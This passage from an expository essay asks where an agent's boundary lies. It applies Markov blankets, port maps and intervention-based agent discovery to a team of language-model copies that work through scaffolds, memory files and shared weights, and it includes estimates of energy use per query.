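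Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the boundary of a program's internal state coincides with its inputs, the program is equivalent to an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process. This gives an exact condition for the interface assumed in reinforcement learning. But every finite set of cells in their world has a boundary of this kind, whether the cells contain a working program or random contents.

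Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, describes the interface with port maps. One port picks out the features of the agent that the environment responds to, and the other picks out the features of the environment that the agent responds to. If μ now includes everything on the agent's side and η everything on the other, the two conditions are:

- μ′ is independent of η, given μ and the environment's port
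- η′ is independent of μ, given η and the agent's port.

Fagan concludes that the ports form a Markov blanket. They form a path blanket if we know the initial states, but the two sides can still share memories that the ports' present values do not explain. Because a port is a function of a system's state, it could in principle follow a moving agent. It could also pass on the whole state, in which case the conditions hold for any division between agent and environment.

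Fagan therefore adds a way to choose a boundary. He defines a system's intelligence as the goal-directed work it does for each nat of information it irreversibly processes, and its "consciousness", in a purely operational sense, as the work it does for each nat it preserves. The best boundary maximises both ratios while exposing as little as possible. However, the two ratios can favour different boundaries. Suppose one program does 10 units of work while erasing 2 nats and preserving 5, and a pair of programs does 24 units while erasing 4 nats and preserving 16. The pair has the higher intelligence, 6 against 5, but the single program has the higher consciousness, 2 against 1.5. The ratios also depend on which work counts as goal-directed, which someone outside the system has to specify.

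### A language model with tools, files and copies

Suppose a company runs ten copies of one language model to maintain a program. Each copy works in a loop. Software called the scaffold sends the model text, the model writes a reply, and the scaffold runs any commands in the reply and adds the results to the text for the next call. The copies keep notes in files and send one another messages.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the scaffold matters because the model is stateless. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything that persists has to be in the scaffold. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe the scaffold's state by four components: the model's current input text, the memory store, a set of on–off flags, and any retrieved documents. The variables for the company's system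 are as follows.

| Variable | What it contains | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, identical in all ten copies | The developer |
| Context | The text a copy reads on its current call, including retrieved documents | That copy's scaffold |
| Output | The text the copy writes | The model call |
| Control state | Flags and counters in the scaffold | That copy's scaffold |
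| Memory files | Notes that last from one task to the next | Any program with permission |
| Incoming data | Results of commands, and messages from users and other copies | The senders and the tools |
| The rest of the world | The company's program, websites and users | Many things, including the copies |

There are at least three places where we could say that an agent ends.

**A single model call** has the cleanest blanket of the three. The internal states are the model's intermediate calculations, the context is the sensory state and the output is the active state. If we know the weights, the context and the output so far, nothing else helps to predict the calculations. A note in a memory file makes no difference until the scaffold copies it into the context. The blanket holds even at a single moment, because a call has no memory of its own.

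If we do not know a model's weights, they can make two copies statistically dependent despite the blanket between them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a bad habit. With the habit it makes a particular mistake in 90 per cent of runs, and without it in 10 per cent. Seeing one copy make the mistake raises the chance that another will make it from 50 to 82 per cent, although the two have never communicated. Once we know whether the weights include the habit, we learn nothing more about the second copy from the first copy's mistake. The weights are a shared cause, as the busy road was for Ana and Ben. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a single set of weights may serve millions of users, so the dependence can extend far beyond one company.

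**One copy with its scaffold and memory.** The inside now includes the context, which was part of the boundary for a single call, as well as the weights, the control state and the memory files. Incoming data are the sensory states, and commands and replies are the active states. This boundary passes Critch's test if everything that enters or leaves goes through those channels. The inside and outside remain dependent given only the present sensory and active states, because the memory files record past events. They become independent given the whole history of those states and the initial contents of the weights and files.

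Information can bypass this boundary through stored files. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) tests agents instructed to check a memory folder before answering, write down what they learn from feedback, and update existing notes instead of duplicating them. If only one copy of the agent can open its folder, the folder can count as internal. But suppose a second copy writes into the folder whether a test has passed, and the two results were equally likely. The outside has then changed the inside directly, and infiltration at that step is 0.69 nats. If this happens once in a hundred steps and nothing else leaks, the average is about 0.007 nats and the maximum is still 0.69, so a boundary can look nearly perfect or badly broken depending on whether we use the average or the maximum.

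We can repair the boundary by counting the folder as part of the environment and treating reading as perception and writing as action. The copy then passes the test again, with fewer internal states. Much as with Otto's notebook, we have changed only where we count the notes.

Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it, and this distinction may matter more here than the amount of leakage. When a single-celled organism opens its membrane to exchange DNA with another, it follows its own decision rule, so the exchange does not violate its boundary. Similarly, if a copy follows its instructions in accepting a colleague's notes, its boundary is crossed but not violated. If an intruder secretly replaced those notes, that would be a violation, even though it could involve the same number of nats.

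If we draw the boundary around the whole team of ten copies, their messages and shared files become internal, so a note from one copy to another is no longer a leak. The blanket then consists of the team's exchanges with users, websites and the program it maintains. If other companies run copies with the same weights, the team's behaviour can still be predictable from the behaviour of those copies. The developer can also change the inside of every copy by replacing the weights, without any message arriving, so we would have to count the update channel as a sensory state too.

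Another way to define an agent's boundary does not depend on communication. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* discusses functional decision theory, in which an agent reasons as if it were choosing the output of a function that may be running in several places. Such an agent would count as itself every part of the world that runs this function, including copies it will never contact. Critch points out that this leaves the boundary undefined until somebody specifies what counts as the same function and what its inputs and outputs are.

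### Why the test does not choose

All three boundaries can pass, and so can many others. If we keep the shared files outside, any group of copies has a blanket made up of its members' inputs and outputs. Ten copies form 1,023 such groups, including each copy alone and the whole team. Three copies chosen at random have as good a blanket as the three that work together on one feature.

People who build and study AI agents draw the boundary for other reasons, and in different places. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* defines an agent as the weights and the scaffold. *SIA* (2026) includes the model, the system prompt (fixed text at the start of every call), and the code that runs tools and extracts answers. It also lists the grader that calculates the reward, although reinforcement learning normally puts the grader in the environment.

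The choice of boundary affects safety testing. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against using a model's answers to written questions to infer how an agent built on it will behave. The paper's reasons are that the scaffold stands between the model and the world, structures the model's planning, and gives it a much larger and more complex stream of inputs. The paper presents its evidence as preliminary and treats the question as open. Test results for a system drawn at the first of the three candidate boundaries may therefore not apply to one drawn at the second.

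Information can also be inside an agent's boundary without affecting what the agent does. Perrier and Bennett give the example of an assistant whose privacy rule is in its memory store. A blanket around the model and its memory would always contain the rule, but the rule cannot influence the next action unless the scaffold retrieves it. They prove that an agent's name, role and constraints can each be in effect at some point during a period without all three ever being in effect at once. Such an agent could answer separate questions about itself correctly and still act against its constraints.

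### Which assumptions hold for software

Much of the earlier theory assumed a steady state. Within a task, a copy's context keeps growing and its notes keep changing, so its probability distribution does not settle. If we sampled the company's service at random times over a month, with the same model and similar requests, we might find a stable distribution over many tasks, but we could infer little from it about any one run. The proof that expected internal states encode correct beliefs also required a Gaussian distribution, which text does not have.

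Another difference is that the thermodynamic results assumed random kicks from a heat bath, while thermal noise hardly ever changes a chip's results because designers keep its voltages far enough apart. The variety in a language model's output comes mainly from software that uses a random-number generator to pick each word. Engineers control this variety with a setting called temperature, which has nothing to do with the chip's temperature. Two copies given the same context and the same starting number for the generator can produce the same text, which is another way the two sides of a boundary can be dependent.

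Path blankets survive these changes best, because they require neither a steady state nor heat.

The link between heat and belief applies much less well to language models. Parr and colleagues tied heat to the fall in variational free energy, but the energy a language model uses depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the text. A surprising sentence and a predictable one of the same length require nearly the same arithmetic, even if they affect the model's predictions very differently. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a Microsoft study, estimates the energy of a query from its length, the model, the hardware and the serving system.

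IntuitionLabs reports that the version published in *Joule* in 2026 puts the median at 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query, and at about 3.91 for a long response with extended reasoning. Google's estimate for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps is similar, at 0.24 watt-hours, as Peters (2025) reported in *How much energy does AI really use?*

A query of 0.31 watt-hours uses about 1,100 joules. At 300 K, that energy is enough for about 2.7 × 10²³ nats at the theoretical minimum of kT each. An answer of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), each chosen freely from 100,000, would carry at most about 5,800 nats. The minimum heat for that much information is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and the query uses roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

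This comparison understates the minimum somewhat, because the chips also discard information at every intermediate step. Fagan's minimum, like Landauer's, applies to every nat that a system irreversibly erases, whether or not the nat concerns the answer. If the model performs 10¹⁴ operations and each discards 16 bits, the minimum rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ joules. The query still uses more than 200 million times that amount. The physical limit holds, but it is too far below actual consumption for measuring heat to reveal a change in belief.

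Energy figures also depend on where we draw the boundary. IntuitionLabs gives a second Google figure of 0.10 watt-hours that counts only the chips, and Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, warns that companies' numbers are hard to compare because they include different things. For agents, Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites an estimate of 50 to 500 watt-hours for a task in which the agent calls a leading model 5 to 50 times. The energy "per interaction" therefore depends greatly on whether an interaction means a single model call or an agent's whole task.

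### Finding agents by intervention

Another approach identifies agents by their decisions instead of by what separates them from their environment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

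Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it 30 per cent. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also choose left if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way.

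Kenton and colleagues capture this by giving each ordinary variable a second one, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism of its position includes how slippery the ice is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which decision rules respond.

A further step separates what an agent values from what it uses. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse would still respond to a change in how its reward depended on the cheese if its choice could affect that reward. The algorithm labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility, and assigns decisions and utilities linked in this way to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues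 prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

This method can distinguish the three candidates, even though they all pass the blanket test. Suppose a command that used to delete temporary files now deletes backups, and nobody updates its documentation. A fresh model call cannot learn of the change, so it keeps using the command. A copy with memory may find the backups missing, make a note, and avoid the command in later tasks. If the team shares its notes, one copy's discovery can change what all ten do. Even a single call might adapt if its context included updated documentation.

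So where the agent ends depends on which changes we let it learn about. Kenton and colleagues accept this. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. They say the same of most policies from reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. For some changes, the company's agent would have to include the developer that retrains the model.

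When Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a human and a robot that share one utility, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They call this result incorrect and hope to fix it. For the same reason, the method would count the ten copies as one agent if they all work towards the same goal, and it might count the user whose goal they share as part of that agent.

A single system can also contain two agents. In actor–critic learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. The algorithm identifies both as agents, because the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, while the critic is trained to predict accurately. A coarser description of the same system has only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. They acknowledge that the labels depend on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out a decision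 but includes its effects, the algorithm labels the effects as decisions. An engineer who recorded only the commands that the scaffold executed, and not the model's output, would attribute the decisions to the scaffold.

So a boundary found through interventions still depends on the choice of variables, as a Markov blanket does. But interventions give a reason to care about one group of copies rather than another, since a randomly chosen group need not adapt as a unit. They are also much easier to carry out on software than on animals.

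### Blanket detection in practice

No published study appears to have used a blanket-detection method to find the boundary of a deployed AI system. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) comes closest, with a proposal for networked robots. Each robot would have a digital twin, a running model of the robot and its surroundings. The twin would regularly estimate the conditional mutual information between its internal states and variables that might belong to its boundary. When two robots approached the same corridor, each one's state would enter the other's blanket, and the network would open a link so that they could coordinate. The proposal draws on work that, like Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, lets variables change roles over time. It uses the blanket to identify which neighbours matter at the moment, after engineers have already told the robots apart.

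Security teams need to find agents on real computers, and they use simpler rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a tool that looks for AI agents running on company machines without permission. It defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a browser. The tool checks only whether a process communicates with a model and has started a shell, directly or through other processes. The model may be on a remote server, so this rule locates the agent in a group of processes on one machine and excludes the model's weights.

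Engineers could still test a proposed Markov blanket for a deployed agent. They could record everything a copy of the agent reads and writes, then replay the run with the same inputs and random numbers while changing one thing outside the proposed boundary, such as a shared file. If the copy's output changed, the file would be affecting it through a route missing from the recorded inputs. The engineers could then add that route to the list of inputs, and the same boundary would pass the next replay.
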